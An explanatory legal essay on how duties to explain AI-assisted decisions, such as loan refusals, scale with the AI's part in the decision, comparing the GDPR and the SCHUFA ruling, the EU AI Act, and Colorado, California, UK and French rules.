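# Scaling the duty to explain an AI-assisted decision to how much the AI determined it

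## Explanation duties and the AI's part in a decision

An explanation duty is a legal duty to tell a person why an organisation made a decision about them, or how a computer system contributed to it. Over the past decade, legislators in the European Union, the United Kingdom, Quebec and some American states have written such duties for decisions about credit, work, housing, health care and public benefits. Because these laws use different terms, this section uses a common set. The *affected person* is the person the decision is about. The *deployer* is the organisation that uses an AI system to make or support the decision. The *AI output* is the score, ranking, classification, recommendation or text that the system produces for that decision. Most of these laws apply only if the AI output played some minimum part in the decision. That minimum varies widely between laws, and there is a respectable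 argument for having none.

### One refused loan

Three banks could refuse the same person a loan in different ways. In the first case, the automatic refusal, software calculates the probability that the applicant will fall behind on payments, compares it with a cut-off and sends out the refusal, and no employee opens the file. In the second, the scored refusal, the same software shows its score to a loan officer, who also has the applicant's payslips and bank statements available, and the officer refuses. In the third, the sorted file, software only puts the documents in order, and the officer reads them and refuses. All three banks could send the applicant identical letters.

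The automatic refusal is the easy case. The preamble to the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives the "automatic refusal of an online credit application" as an example of a decision that needs safeguards, and the Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) relied on that example in *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023). Under the UK's *Data (Use and Access) Act 2025*, the bank must give the applicant information about the decision and let her make representations, obtain human intervention and contest the result. In Quebec, according to the law firm Torys (2022), an organisation must notify the person when it makes the decision. If asked, it must also disclose the personal information it used and the reasons and principal factors behind the outcome.

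The laws differ on whether they cover a loan refusal that an officer makes with the help of a score. Quebec's provision covers only exclusively automated decisions, so it doesn't apply to the bank if an officer makes the decision. In the UK, the answer depends on whether there was "meaningful human involvement", and whoever judges that must consider how far the decision rested on profiling, meaning the automated evaluation of a person. The California Privacy Protection Agency's *Final Statement of Reasons and Updated Informative Digest* sets out a test. The officer must know how to use and interpret the output, review it together with other relevant information, and have authority to make or change the decision. If the officer does all that, the state's rules on automated decisions don't apply to the lender. With the same officer and score, Colorado's new law, the Colorado General Assembly's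 *Senate Bill 26-189* (2026), would still apply to the lender if the score affected the outcome. Article 86 of the EU's AI Act would also apply, because it covers decisions that a deployer takes "on the basis of the output" of certain high-risk systems (AI Act Service Desk, *Article 86*).

Most of these laws do not cover software that only sorts files for a person to review. Colorado's law expressly exempts tools used solely to summarise, organise or present information for human review. But sorting can affect the decision. If the software lists the safest-looking loan applicants first and the month's lending budget runs out halfway down the list, the order helps determine who gets a loan. The output is then a ranking, which the Colorado exemption does not cover.

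The applicant with the sorted file can still get an explanation. Under US federal credit law, creditors must send refused applicants a notice giving the main reasons, whether a person or a machine made the decision. An explanation can include both the reasons for the decision and a *role statement*, which describes what the AI system did in reaching it. A law can require either without the other, and much of the disagreement about scaling comes from people who have different parts in mind.

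### Four things a law can scale

A legislature that scales the duty to explain an AI-assisted decision has four things to set, and it can set each separately.

The most obvious way to scale the duty is through its *trigger*, the condition a decision must meet before any explanation is required. California's regulator narrowed its trigger considerably in a single revision. Its November 2024 proposal covered technology that would "substantially facilitate" human decision-making. After public comments, the agency changed the verb to "replace" and defined "substantially replace" as using the output to make a decision without human involvement. It said it wanted to focus on a higher-risk use, simplify compliance for businesses and align more closely with other jurisdictions, and it kept open the option of widening the definition later. The narrower wording can determine whether a refusal based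 on a score must be explained at all.

A law can also scale the *content* of the explanation. Article 86 requires the deployer to explain the role of the AI system and "the main elements of the decision taken". Under the GDPR, a deployer must explain the procedure and principles it applied. *CJEU, judgment of 27 February 2025, C-203/22, Dun & Bradstreet Austria*, a summary of a later ruling by the German lawyer Thomas Helbing, adds that neither a complex formula nor a description of every step is enough. According to Zweifel-Keegan (2026), in *A view from DC*, California requires a notice before use that covers the type of output, whether it is the sole factor or one of several, and the human's role. Since the California rule applies only where no human is properly involved, the last item is presumably meant to cover *token review*, human sign-off that in practice never changes what the system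 proposes. Content is the natural place for gradation, since a bank could describe a minor score in a sentence and an automatic refusal in a page. But these laws mostly require everything on their list once a decision meets the trigger, and nothing below it.

Lawmakers must also choose when an explanation is due. A Colorado deployer must give notice before it uses a system that falls under the act, and a statement of the system's role within thirty days of an adverse outcome. California's agency, in the same revision that narrowed its trigger, deleted a draft duty to notify people after an adverse decision, so an affected person gets a notice beforehand and must then ask for an explanation. Platform workers, such as couriers who get their jobs through an app, have a right to reasons "without undue delay" under an EU directive that member states had until December 2026 to put into national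 law, according to the campaign group Privacy International. A duty that starts only on request is weaker than it looks, because a rejected applicant has to suspect that there is something to ask about.

The last is *proof*, meaning who must show what, and to whom. In Austria, a mobile phone operator refused a customer a contract worth €10 a month after the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet Austria had scored her automatically. The agency had told her, among other things, that certain socio-demographic data had received "equal weighting". In 2019 a federal court found its explanation inadequate, but the agency added nothing, and the enforcing authority in Vienna accepted that. When she went back to court, the Vienna administrative court saw clear signs that the explanation was false. The information the agency gave her showed very good credit standing, while the actual profiling had treated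 her as unable to afford €10 a month. According to the later EU judgment, available on the free case law database BAILII, the Vienna court reasoned that the right to an explanation would be useless if she could not check it, since any company could supply incorrect information. A court-appointed expert wanted the agency to disclose her data, the formula and the value it assigned to each factor, along with a list of the scores that the same rule had produced in the six months before and after hers, so that she could verify the rest.

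Legislators can reduce this problem by requiring deployers to keep evidence. Without such rules, an affected person has a right to an explanation but no way to tell whether it is true. The GDPR requires the organisation in charge of the data to be able to demonstrate that it complies, and Colorado requires deployers to keep the necessary records for at least three years.

In French law, an algorithm's role in a decision affects the penalty for omitting the required notice, but not the duty to give it. Public bodies have transparency duties whenever they use an algorithm to take, or help take, a decision about an individual, as the government's information site Vie publique explains. The threshold is very low, since the official guide, data.gouv.fr's *Fiche pratique : l'obligation de mention explicite*, counts even a spreadsheet or a paper scoring grid as an algorithm. The notice on the decision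 must name the responsible body and the purpose of the processing, and must tell people that they can obtain the rules behind it and how to do so. The Assemblée nationale's *Amendement n° 10* (2018), which the government proposed and the deputies adopted, varies the sanction with what its explanatory note calls the algorithm's degree of intervention. If the notice is missing, the decision is void only where the algorithm was its sole basis.

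### What explanations are for

Whether any of these settings should follow the AI's share depends on what the explanation is supposed to do for the affected person.

The explanation should help the applicant understand the decision, which is the first purpose given in the French guide. In slides for the California Privacy Protection Agency (2022), the law scholar Andrew Selbst called explanations of individual outcomes "dignity-enhancing", but he also noted that they are often underspecified and easy to manipulate. In all three loan cases, the applicant seems to need reasons to understand the decision. Those reasons should include the software's role to the extent that it contributed to the decision.

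The explanation should let the applicant correct errors. If the bank has recorded her monthly income as €1,900 when it is €2,900, she can correct it only if she learns that income counted against her. The AI's share in the decision hardly matters here, because a wrong figure distorts a human officer's judgment as surely as a model's output. How much she may correct can differ. Colorado lets people fix factually wrong personal data but not opinions, predictions or scores, so an applicant there can dispute the income figure but not the score the bank derived from it.

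An explanation should let a refused applicant contest the decision. The heading of the CJEU's press release on the Austrian dispute, *Automated credit assessment* (2025), says the explanation must enable the person "to understand and challenge the automated decision". If a score was used, she needs to know about it, because arguing about her payslips won't help if the officer was in fact following the score. The European Union's directive on platform work, *Directive (EU) 2024/2831* (2024), also provides remedies when a challenge succeeds. According to a summary by Equinet (2024), the network of European equality bodies, a platform whose decision infringes a worker's rights must rectify it within two weeks, or pay adequate compensation if it cannot.

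Finally, explanations let other people check the decision-maker. A regulator who reads a thousand refusal letters can ask whether the stated reasons match the bank's practice, whether one group of applicants fares worse, and whether the officers who the bank says make the decisions ever depart from the score. This purpose depends on the role statement more than the others do, and it is also the easiest for a deployer to defeat, because the applicant will rarely notice if the statement is wrong.

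### The legal wording

The phrases below are ordered by how much AI influence their ordinary meaning requires, from most to least. *Influence* here means how much the AI output changed, or could have changed, the outcome.

| Phrase | Law | What it triggers |
|---|---|---|
| "solely" | GDPR, Article 22 | Information about the logic involved; human intervention; a chance to contest |
| "determining role" | GDPR, Article 22, as the CJEU interpreted it in 2023 | The same duties, for the agency that produces the score |
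| "substantially replace" | California's privacy regulations | Notice before use; the system's logic and the outcome on request |
| "materially influence" | Colorado Senate Bill 26-189 | Notice before use; a role statement within 30 days of an adverse outcome |
| "on the basis of" | EU AI Act, Article 86 | An explanation of the AI system's role and the main elements of the decision |
| Any use ("taken or supported") | EU Platform Work Directive, Article 11 | An explanation of the decision; review on request |

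The ranking of these phrases is less certain than it looks in a table. California's phrase sounds weaker than the GDPR's "solely", but the agency defines it as no human involvement, which makes the two roughly equivalent. Specialists disagree about Colorado's wording. The law firm Goodwin judged in *Colorado Enacts Law Repealing and Replacing Landmark Colorado AI Act* (2026) that the "substantial factor" test in the state's previous act had probably set a higher bar than the new wording. Another firm, Ogletree Deakins, called the new standard the higher one. If law firms disagree about this, a bank will struggle to judge whether the AI's part in a loan officer's decision meets either standard.

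Besides testing the AI's role, most of these laws set a threshold for the decision's *stakes*, meaning how much it matters to the affected person. The GDPR requires legal or similarly significant effects, California requires a "significant decision", and Colorado requires a "consequential" one.

### Three views

On one view, the special duty to explain applies only when the AI in effect makes the decision, because then no person has weighed the applicant's case. On another, the duty should grow with the AI's share in the decision, from a short statement of its role when its score was one factor among several to a full explanation when the score settled the matter. On a third, the duty should depend on the stakes, so that someone refused a mortgage receives reasons whether a person or an AI made the decision.

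These views differ little on the automatic refusal but more on the scored one. Anyone who ties the duty to influence has to say what it means for an output to determine an outcome, since the officer might have refused on the payslips alone, or the score might have made her read them more harshly. A bank with ten thousand decisions on file may be able to estimate how often the score changes the result, but the applicant wants to know whether it changed theirs. The bank also writes the role statement itself, and if a larger AI role brings a heavier duty, it has a reason to understate that role. Supporters of the stakes view avoid most of this measuring, but they would require explanations for many decisions in which software played no significant part, and they still have to settle whether the applicant should be told about the score.

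## The view that explanation is owed when the machine in effect decides

Supporters of the narrowest of the three views would impose the duty to explain only when no person who weighed the case can give reasons for the decision. If a loan officer weighs an application and refuses it, the applicant can ask her for reasons, her manager can question her, and a judge can call her as a witness. After an automatic refusal, they have nobody to ask, and supporters see the duty as a remedy for that gap. An officer who looked at a score before deciding can mention it if it mattered, as she might mention a bad reference from a landlord.

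They add two practical arguments. The first is that lenders use software at nearly every stage of an application, and a customer who gets a notice about each use will soon stop reading them, including the notice that nobody opened her file. The second is that it costs money to give officers the training, time and authority to overrule a score. A bank has little reason to spend that money if it owes the same explanation whether its officers think about the score or just sign off on it. Exempting decisions that officers really review gives the bank a reason to pay for that review.

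### What lenders ask for

Colorado's attorney general has been writing rules for the state's new act, which covers an AI output that is more than a trivial ("non-de minimis") factor in a decision. Two American trade associations, SIFMA (which represents broker-dealers, investment banks and asset managers) and AFSA (which represents consumer lenders), have asked him to take human review into account when interpreting that phrase.

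SIFMA's *Comments on the Pre-Rulemaking Considerations Document* (2026) proposes that an AI output should count only if it directly determines the outcome, works as a gate that applicants must pass, carries decisive or nearly decisive weight, or goes to a reviewer who lacks the authority, time, training or information to overrule it. The output should not count where a qualified reviewer understands it and its limits, looks independently at other evidence and has practical authority to change the result. An officer with four minutes per file would probably fail this fairly demanding test. SIFMA would also exclude tools that merely support professional judgement, such as translation, transcription, document indexing and fraud alerts that staff go on to investigate.

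The consumer lenders object mostly to the act's breadth. According to AFSA's *Colorado Automated Decision-Making Technology Act (SB 26-189) Pre-Rulemaking Comments* (2026), the act as written would cover an employee who collects an applicant's details with pen and paper, runs a standard regression on them and gives the result any part in the decision. Lenders have used such calculations since the 1950s, and federal law has regulated the lending decisions since the 1970s.

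Both associations warn that extra notices will confuse customers. SIFMA worries that an applicant could receive federal and Colorado notices that explain the same refusal differently. The further claim that people stop reading needs evidence from applicants, though experience with cookie banners makes it plausible.

AFSA's *Colorado Automated Decision-Making Technology Act (SB 26-189) Rules* (2026), a letter on the draft rules, reports one member's estimate that compliance for adverse employment decisions would take four to six months of work and cost more than $200,000, for ten to fifteen covered decisions a year. That comes to over $13,000 per decision in the first year. The estimate covers everything the rules require, including human review on request and record-keeping, so explanations account for only part of the cost.

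AFSA's letters also weaken the argument about incentives. In its July letter, AFSA predicts that a person who reviews the same information as the model will reach the same result. It adds that a tested model can be fairer than an individual's discretion, which regulators have long treated as a source of discrimination in lending. A lender who believes this has little reason to want officers who depart from the score. The view can survive this objection, since it requires the reviewer to be accountable more than to decide better than the model, and a lender who trusts its model can keep using it and provide the explanation. But AFSA also asks that reviewers not be required to use a different method from the system's, or to exercise their power to override in every instance. An officer who applies the system's method to the system's data adds very little for the applicant. Whether the exemption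 rewards real review therefore depends on how closely regulators examine what reviewers do.

The two associations also differ on cut-offs. Suppose a bank refuses everyone with a credit score below 600. SIFMA's test would count the score, because it works as a gate. AFSA, commenting on Colorado's two draft definitions, wants a documented and consistently applied cut-off to count as a factor independent of the AI output. SIFMA is unsure about cases where analysts set the thresholds and a model applies them to each account, and it asked the attorney general whether the analysts' earlier work is enough human involvement. On the view's own reasoning it shouldn't be, because the argument began with a person who had weighed the particular applicant's case, and the analysts had not done that. SIFMA's *Comments on the Proposed Automated Decision-Making Technology* (2026) goes further in the lenders'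 favour on applications sorted by software. SIFMA argues there that software which selects applications for human review does not influence the human decision, even though the selection can determine which applications a person reads at all.

### Article 22 of the GDPR, step by step

The best-known law built on this view is Article 22 of the GDPR. It gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if the decision has a legal effect on them or affects them in a similarly significant way.

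The regulation does not define "decision". Under its preamble, a decision may include a "measure", and the CJEU has read the word broadly enough to cover the result of a calculation. The requirement that a decision have legal or similarly significant effects is also fairly easy to meet in the cases that people bring to court. A public body changes someone's legal position when it denies her a benefit. Refusing her a loan has no legal effect, since she had no right to one, but the preamble gives online credit refusal and recruitment without human intervention as examples of similarly significant effects.

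Most of the difficulty lies in "solely". Read literally, the word would let a company avoid Article 22 by having an employee press a button. The EU's national data protection regulators addressed this in guidelines adopted in October 2017 and revised in February 2018. Under the central passage, which the Dutch law professor Zwenne (2022) quotes in a set of slides, a decision is not based solely on automated processing if a person reviews the result and takes other factors into account in making the final decision. Zwenne interprets this to mean that the human's part must not be merely symbolic. Under the guidelines, Article 22 still applies if an employee routinely applies the profiles that a system generates, with no actual influence on the result. For a decision to fall outside the article, the reviewer must have the authority and competence to change it, and should consider all the relevant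 data. The distinction between meaningful human involvement and token review comes from these guidelines, and the Californian and Colorado texts use very similar criteria.

If a decision meets all three conditions, the organisation may take it only if it is necessary for a contract with the person, EU or national law authorises it with suitable safeguards, or the person has explicitly consented. The CJEU treats this rule as a prohibition in principle, which binds the organisation whether or not anybody objects. If the organisation relies on contract or consent, it must still let the person obtain human intervention, give her point of view and contest the decision.

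The duty to explain is in a different article. Under Article 15(1)(h), a person can ask an organisation whether it makes automated decisions about her and, if it does, obtain "meaningful information about the logic involved", together with the significance and likely consequences for her. Articles 13 and 14 require the organisation to provide the same information without being asked. All of these provisions refer back to Article 22, so the same test triggers both the ban and the duty to explain. That helps to explain why the threshold is so high, since legislators have good reason to limit what they forbid but much less reason to limit what must be explained.

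The wording leaves room for a broader reading, because the duty to give information about the logic applies "at least in those cases". Metikoš (2023), in a Dutch case note, lists as unsettled whether the right extends to automated decisions outside Article 22.

### The SCHUFA case

The CJEU first interpreted Article 22 in *OQ v Land Hessen*, usually called *SCHUFA* after the German credit agency involved. A lender had refused OQ a loan after SCHUFA passed on negative information about her. She asked SCHUFA what data it held and told it to erase entries that she said were wrong. SCHUFA told her the score and described its methods in broad terms, but it cited trade secrecy and would not tell her which elements it had counted or how it weighted them. It added that it only supplied information and that its customers made the decisions. She complained to the data protection commissioner of Hesse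 in October 2018. He rejected the complaint in June 2020, and she appealed to the administrative court in Wiesbaden, which asked the CJEU to interpret Article 22.

SCHUFA's last argument was that Article 22 covers decisions, and that the bank made the decision while the agency calculated a score. This was a strong argument on the ordinary meaning of the words. In December 2023 the CJEU held that the score was itself a decision. The court read "decision" broadly enough to include the result of calculating someone's creditworthiness. The processing condition was met because SCHUFA produced the score by automated means. For the effect on the applicant, the judges relied on the Wiesbaden court's finding that when a consumer applies to a bank for a loan, an insufficient score leads to refusal "in almost all cases". They concluded that a score with that "determining role" at the very least affects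 the applicant significantly.

The judges thus treated the making of the score as the decision. They applied "solely" to that step, which involved no person, so they never had to ask how much thought the bank's staff gave to the refusal, and an officer's signature on the letter made no difference.

The judges also gave a policy reason. If only the bank's refusal counted as a decision, the agency would owe the applicant no information about its logic, because it would have decided nothing. The bank might owe her that information but generally wouldn't have it, because it had bought only the score. The court described this as a gap in legal protection and a risk that Article 22 would be circumvented. This argument is persuasive for anyone who thinks the duty exists because nobody can give reasons. The bank's officer can't explain a score when she can't see how it was calculated, and only the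 agency can.

The CJEU held that Article 22 applies to an automatically produced score where a third party "draws strongly" on it to establish, carry out or end a contract with the person. The phrase came from the Wiesbaden court's question, and the CJEU repeated it without specifying how strong the reliance must be. The finding that banks refuse "almost all" applicants with low scores has no percentage attached. It was also a finding of fact by one national court, which the CJEU took as given, so another court with evidence about other banks might reach a different result. The finding covers only low scores. A bank might refuse nearly everyone below a threshold but read every file above it with care, and an applicant refused despite a good score could hardly claim that the score had determined her refusal. The judges also did not ask whether the banks would have refused the same people without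 the score, the question the US Supreme Court thought decisive for credit reports in *Safeco v. Burr* (2007).

In Verfassungsblog's *To Score Is to Decide* (2023), Nathan Genicot welcomes the ruling but points out that, awkwardly, the same score could be a decision when one bank uses it as its only criterion and not when another treats it as one element among several. Yet the agency has to give some of its information before it processes the data, when it does not know who will buy the score or how they will use it. Landlords, employers and insurers use credit scores too. Genicot suggests always treating agencies' scores as decisions. He points to the US Fair Credit Reporting Act, which requires agencies, on request and for a reasonable fee, to disclose a consumer's score and the key factors that lowered it, however the score is later used. That approach would be simpler to apply, but it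 would drop the requirement that the machine in effect made the decision.

### What the explanation must contain

Once the duty is triggered, it is substantial. In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), the case about the refused €10 phone contract, the Court of Justice of the European Union explained that the main purpose of "meaningful information" is to let the person use her rights under Article 22. She cannot do that without understanding the reasons for the decision, so Article 15(1)(h) gives her a genuine right to an explanation of both how the mechanism works and the result it reached in her case.

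The company must explain the procedure and principles clearly enough for her to understand which of her personal data it used, however complex the system is. It need not hand over the algorithm. The court suggested that, for profiling like this, it could be enough to tell her how far a change in her data would have led to a different result. For example, a bank might write that she would have met the threshold with a monthly income €400 higher, an explanation most people can use.

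The judges also dealt with the apparent mismatch between what the agency told the Austrian customer and how it had actually profiled her. If the two differ, the agency must explain the difference and the profiling it really carried out. A company that wants to protect a trade secret must give the information to the regulator or the court, which then balances the interests case by case. The judges rejected an Austrian provision that, as a rule, excluded access whenever a business secret was at risk.

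The explanation covers only the scoring. It leaves out what anyone at the phone company did with the score, how often the company departs from it, and whether anybody looked at it. On the narrow view, these omissions are not a defect, because the score had already decided the matter. They become a defect once there is doubt that it did.

### How a court judged human involvement

The judges in *SCHUFA* treated the decision as made before any human was involved, so they did not have to say when human review is genuine. The Amsterdam appeal court had to answer that question eight months earlier, in April 2023, in cases that drivers brought against the ride-hailing companies Uber and Ola.

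Uber had cut off several drivers for alleged fraud. Its software flagged suspicious behaviour, and according to WageIndicator's *March 2021*, a summary of the first ruling, a deactivation followed only when two employees of the risk team agreed on it. The lower court accepted this as human intervention, so the drivers had no right to an account of the logic. WageIndicator's *April 2023* reports that on appeal, Uber told the judges that staff in Kraków had investigated each case by hand after a fraud signal. The judges found that Uber had not shown that this was much more than "a purely symbolic act". The drivers had received a notice, but had no personal contact with anyone and no hearing. The court also had no examples or figures for cases in which staff had spoken to a driver after a temporary block and used that conversation to decide whether to make it permanent.

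This reasoning matters for the narrow view because the appeal court put the burden on Uber, the only party that knew what its staff did, and asked for evidence of review in practice, where the lower court had accepted a procedure. AFSA's September letter argues that a hiring process with an automated score and two human reviewers is not meaningfully automated. The Uber appeal suggests that the number of reviewers does not decide the question, since two people who each confirm what the software proposes still provide only token review.

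WageIndicator's *April 2023* reports that the Ola drivers had asked about ride allocation and two kinds of profile, a "fraud probability score" and an "earning profile". Across the Uber and Ola cases, the appeal court treated many things as automated decisions, including ride allocation, price calculation, driver ratings, fraud probability scores and deactivations for suspected fraud. A Dutch court therefore treated a score as a decision before the CJEU did. Eurofound's *Amsterdam Court of Appeal rules Uber violated data protection rights* (2023) reports that the court also refused to let the companies use trade secrecy to withhold information needed to explain the decisions. In October 2023 a court ruled that Uber had failed to comply and ordered it to pay €584,000 in penalties, plus €4,000 for each further day. In a Dutch class action, WIE International claims that Uber's automated pay-setting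 and ride allocation breach the Article 22 ban because they involve no human at all.

### The British and Californian versions

The British reform of 2025 kept the trigger but dropped most of the ban. Organisations may now take solely automated decisions for most purposes if they offer the safeguards described earlier, and the old restrictions survive mainly for decisions that use sensitive data such as health or ethnicity. The act writes the European regulators' guidance on meaningful human involvement into statute, and ministers can specify by regulation what does or does not count. Because the extent of profiling bears on that test, a British bank whose officer signs off refusals has to ask how much the score determined them before it can say whether the officer's part was meaningful. The trigger is still yes or no, but applying it now involves a question of degree. And since the duty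 to explain no longer comes with a prohibition for most decisions, Britain has less reason to keep the trigger so high.

California's three-part test, described earlier, concerns what the reviewer is able to do. AFSA reads it as not requiring reviewers to use their authority in every instance, so an officer who has never departed from a score could still pass if she studies the files and is free to disagree. The Amsterdam judges would have wanted to know about any disagreements. An officer may think about each case and still agree with a good model every time, so a record without overrides doesn't prove token review, but it is a fair reason to ask the bank for more evidence. A test of capacity alone gives the regulator less reason to ask.

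The agency's earlier draft would have made much of this unnecessary. It included the phrase "substantially facilitate", which covered cases where the output was a key factor in a human's decision, such as when a reviewer relied mainly on a score. It would have covered the scored refusal even with an attentive officer. When California dropped the phrase, the rule came to depend on whether a human was involved instead of how much weight the score carried. Industry groups now treat California's rule as the standard for other states. The technology trade association CCIA (2026) contrasts Colorado's low threshold with California's requirement that the technology "replace or substantially replace" human decision-making.

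In November 2025, the European Commission proposed rewording Article 22 as part of its Digital Omnibus package. The new text would list the situations in which solely automated decisions are allowed and make clear that a company may automate a decision needed for a contract even if a person could have taken it. This would loosen the ban, but because the Commission kept the word "solely", the trigger for explanations would stay largely unchanged.

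### The heavily automated decision

The obvious objection to a yes-or-no trigger is that people just below it may get no explanation. Suppose one bank refuses 98 of every 100 applicants with a low score, and another refuses 70 because payslips sometimes reassure its officers. A low-scoring applicant at the first bank can obtain an explanation of her score under the rule in *SCHUFA*. At the second bank she may well get nothing, just like an applicant whose file an officer read without a score, although the score was probably the main reason for her refusal too.

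*SCHUFA* allows a better reply to this than Article 22's wording suggests. A court can ask whether whoever acted after each automated step drew strongly on it, rather than whether a human touched the final decision. Where they did, having a human make the final decision is no defence. This covers many decisions that a literal reading of "solely" would leave out, and it places the duty on the party that can carry it out. Supporters of the narrow view can fairly say that they never meant to exempt a bank whose officers follow the score, and that this reading covers such a bank.

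The reply has limits. The CJEU's answer concerns a score that one organisation produces and passes to another. If a bank builds its own scoring model, it has both the decision and the logic, so the gap between agency and lender disappears. The applicant then has to rely on the regulators' guidance about token review, which an officer who occasionally departs from the score will probably satisfy. The applicant also cannot tell how strongly her bank relies on scores. In *SCHUFA* the national court supplied that fact, but ordinarily the bank holds the evidence, and a bank that would rather not explain has a reason to describe the score as one factor among many. However generously a court reads "strongly", some applicants will fall just short of the threshold.

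A defender might accept all this and reply that every legal threshold leaves someone just beneath it, and that the applicant at the second bank at least has an officer who can tell her why she was refused. The view began from that point, but nothing in Articles 15 or 22 obliges the officer to tell her. In the United States, lenders must give the main reasons for a refusal in a federal credit notice, so an applicant whose case falls below a narrow trigger loses only the account of what the software did. Where no such general duty exists, she can lose both the reasons and that account.

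## The view that explanation should grow with the AI's share

Supporters of a graded duty start with an applicant whose bank's officers usually follow the AI's score but sometimes depart from it. Under a yes-or-no trigger, her case falls just below the threshold and she is owed no explanation. Supporters would give her one, though somewhat shorter than the one owed at a bank that nearly always follows the score.

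Proponents mainly argue that the law should treat similar cases alike. An AI output's influence on a decision can range from none to total, so any threshold a legislature sets will separate some applicants whose cases hardly differ. Under a graded duty, a small difference in influence leads to a small difference in the explanation. Classifying a case exactly also matters less. A bank that slightly underestimates the weight of its score sends a letter that is slightly too short, whereas under a yes-or-no rule it might have wrongly sent nothing.

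Supporters also argue that a person can contest the machine's part in a decision only if she knows how large it was. If a bank tells her only that it uses a score, she can't know whether to argue about the score or about her payslips. A graded duty would also partly address the lenders' complaint about too many notices, since a minor use of software would need only one sentence.

A legislature can write this idea into law by requiring every deployer to report the AI's share, however small, or by requiring more explanation where the share was larger. The laws closest to this view, in France, the EU and Australia, combine the two approaches, and none of them has a true sliding scale.

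### The French rule, item by item

A 2016 law, the *loi pour une République numérique*, requires French public bodies to explain their algorithms. The Défenseur des droits' *Algorithmes, systèmes d'IA et services publics* (2024), a report by France's independent defender of the rights of public service users, describes two stages. The public body puts a notice on the decision. If the affected person asks for more, the public body must send her four sets of information about the algorithm, in a form she can understand.

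Etalab's *Expliquer les algorithmes publics* (2023), a guide from the French state's open-data department, describes a real case in which a social landlord's allocation committee ranks applications for homes by criteria such as family situation, disability and the size of home requested. Suppose such a committee turns down a family and the family asks why.

The landlord must first explain the "degree and mode" of the algorithm's contribution to the decision. It might say that software scored each application, that the committee read the thirty highest-scoring files, and that the family's file ranked forty-first. The mode is more useful to the family here than any percentage would be, because it shows that nobody on the committee read their file.

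The data and their sources come next. The household's size may come from the family's form and its income from the tax office. If the income is wrong, the family has to have the tax office correct it, or the mistake will recur next year.

The landlord must also give the parameters and any weights as it applied them to this family, so a general table of points would not be enough. The family should be able to see that overcrowding is worth fifteen points and that they received none, although five of them live in two rooms. This item is the most useful of the four for contesting a decision, because it shows how the landlord applied the general rule to them.

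The last item is the operations the algorithm performed. In this example it added the points, sorted the files and put the older application first in a tie. The family can redo the sum, and if fifteen more points would have put them in the first thirty, they have a strong argument.

Etalab's guide applies the duty to the software that the medical call service SOS Médecins uses to rank calls by urgency, and to the ranking of requests for nursery places. It excludes a tool that suggests employers to jobseekers, because the public body takes no decision there, and the software that selects taxpayers for fraud checks, because the law protects it as secret. French law therefore covers software that only puts people in a queue, unlike most of the other laws.

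The French rule requires the same four items from a landlord that uses a points table as a minor aid and from one that follows the table without question. Only the answers and the penalty for leaving out the notice differ. Someone who wants the burden to shrink with the AI's share would find this excessive, especially as the rule also covers spreadsheets. But the rule stops a public body from avoiding an explanation by deciding for itself that its algorithm was unimportant.

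### How far French public bodies comply

The record is poor, at least for the part of the law that outsiders can easily check. Public bodies with more than fifty staff must publish the rules of the main algorithms behind their individual decisions. The Défenseur des droits reports that several observers doubt this duty has had much effect, and that some say it has been a dead letter since 2016, with a few exceptions. Etalab's overview of existing inventories lists three from France, published by Antibes, the Nantes metropolitan area and the employment agency Pôle Emploi.

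The Défenseur des droits partly blames the lack of sanctions. A missing notice can void a fully automated decision, but a body that never publishes its rules faces no penalty. Responsibility is also spread among several officials, often with nobody clearly in charge, and an employee may not recognise a request under this law if it doesn't cite the right article.

Someone who gets no answer faces a slow procedure. Under the model notice in Etalab's guide, she must wait a month and then has two months to go to CADA, the commission on access to administrative documents. CADA's opinions do not bind the public body, so she may still need to go to court. Secrecy can also block a request. When someone asked for the model that the family benefits agency, Cnaf, uses to score claimants for fraud checks, CADA refused access to the variables and weights in current use but allowed access to those of retired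 models. Where a private supplier owns the software, the public body may need the supplier's consent to release the source code.

Few people complain to the Défenseur des droits about any of this. Complainants usually contest the result rather than the process, and the report attributes this to the automated part being hard to see. The low number of complaints is therefore weaker evidence that the system works. The difficulty of seeing the automated part is also a problem for any duty to explain that applies only on request.

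Machine learning makes the third item much harder to supply. A points table has known weights, but a model that has learned from past cases may have thousands, possibly none of which correspond to anything a family would recognise. The Défenseur des droits cites the legal scholar Winston Maxwell, who thinks that explanation methods can show approximate weights but that the exact ones will remain unknown. Etalab's guide concludes that public bodies may use machine learning they cannot explain only as a decision aid, with a human in the loop. The Défenseur des droits points out that public bodies owe the four items for decision aids too, and asks the government to determine which systems they can lawfully use this way. The Défenseur des droits has the better argument on the text, because if a body must give the weights it applied in a person's case, having an official sign the letter doesn't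 supply them.

### Article 86 of the AI Act

The European Union took up a similar idea in Article 86 of the AI Act, which also applies to private companies. According to the text on the AI Act Service Desk, a person may ask for an explanation if a decision has legal or similarly significant effects on her and she considers that it harms her health, safety or fundamental rights. Because the text says "that they consider", she doesn't have to prove the harm before she gets the explanation. The system must be on the Act's list of high-risk uses in Annex III, which includes credit scoring and recruitment. Article 86 excludes systems for critical infrastructure, although they are also on the list.

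Article 86 of the EU AI Act applies only to decisions the deployer took "on the basis of the output" of a high-risk AI system, but it doesn't specify how much the output must have counted. In ordinary language, the phrase covers a loan officer who looked at a score and let it weigh against the applicant, but not one who never opened it. The Défenseur des droits observes that the article doesn't distinguish between fully and partly automated decisions. Article 86 may still miss some minor uses, because Article 6(3) excludes certain systems that don't materially influence decisions from the high-risk class.

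The explanation of the AI system's role and of the decision's main elements must be "clear and meaningful". For the scored refusal, that should mean saying what the score was for, when the officer saw it, what else she considered and the grounds for refusing. The account of the AI's role has to vary with the facts, so the content of the explanation depends on the AI's share in the decision, although the right to an explanation does not.

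Article 86 applies only where EU law does not already provide the same right elsewhere. BEUC's *Consumers’ right to explanation under AI decision making* (2026), a position paper from the umbrella group of European consumer organisations, interprets this to mean that the GDPR's right to an explanation, where it applies, replaces the one in Article 86. On this reading, an applicant who is refused automatically would rely on the GDPR, and an applicant whose officer used a score would rely on Article 86. Together the two laws come close to a two-step scale, though an odd one. The GDPR applicant gets a detailed account of the scoring alone, while the Article 86 applicant may learn less about the scoring but is entitled to the main elements of the whole decision.

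BEUC wants the European Commission to issue guidelines that read the article broadly. It argues that an explanation must let people recognise a breach of the law, such as a company's failure to tell them about the high-risk system or a lack of effective human oversight, and then complain to the authority that enforces the Act. It also wants deployers to explain decisions without waiting for a request, and to give a reasoned refusal within a short, fixed time if they think they owe no explanation. BEUC warns that otherwise the right could become a purely formal obligation.

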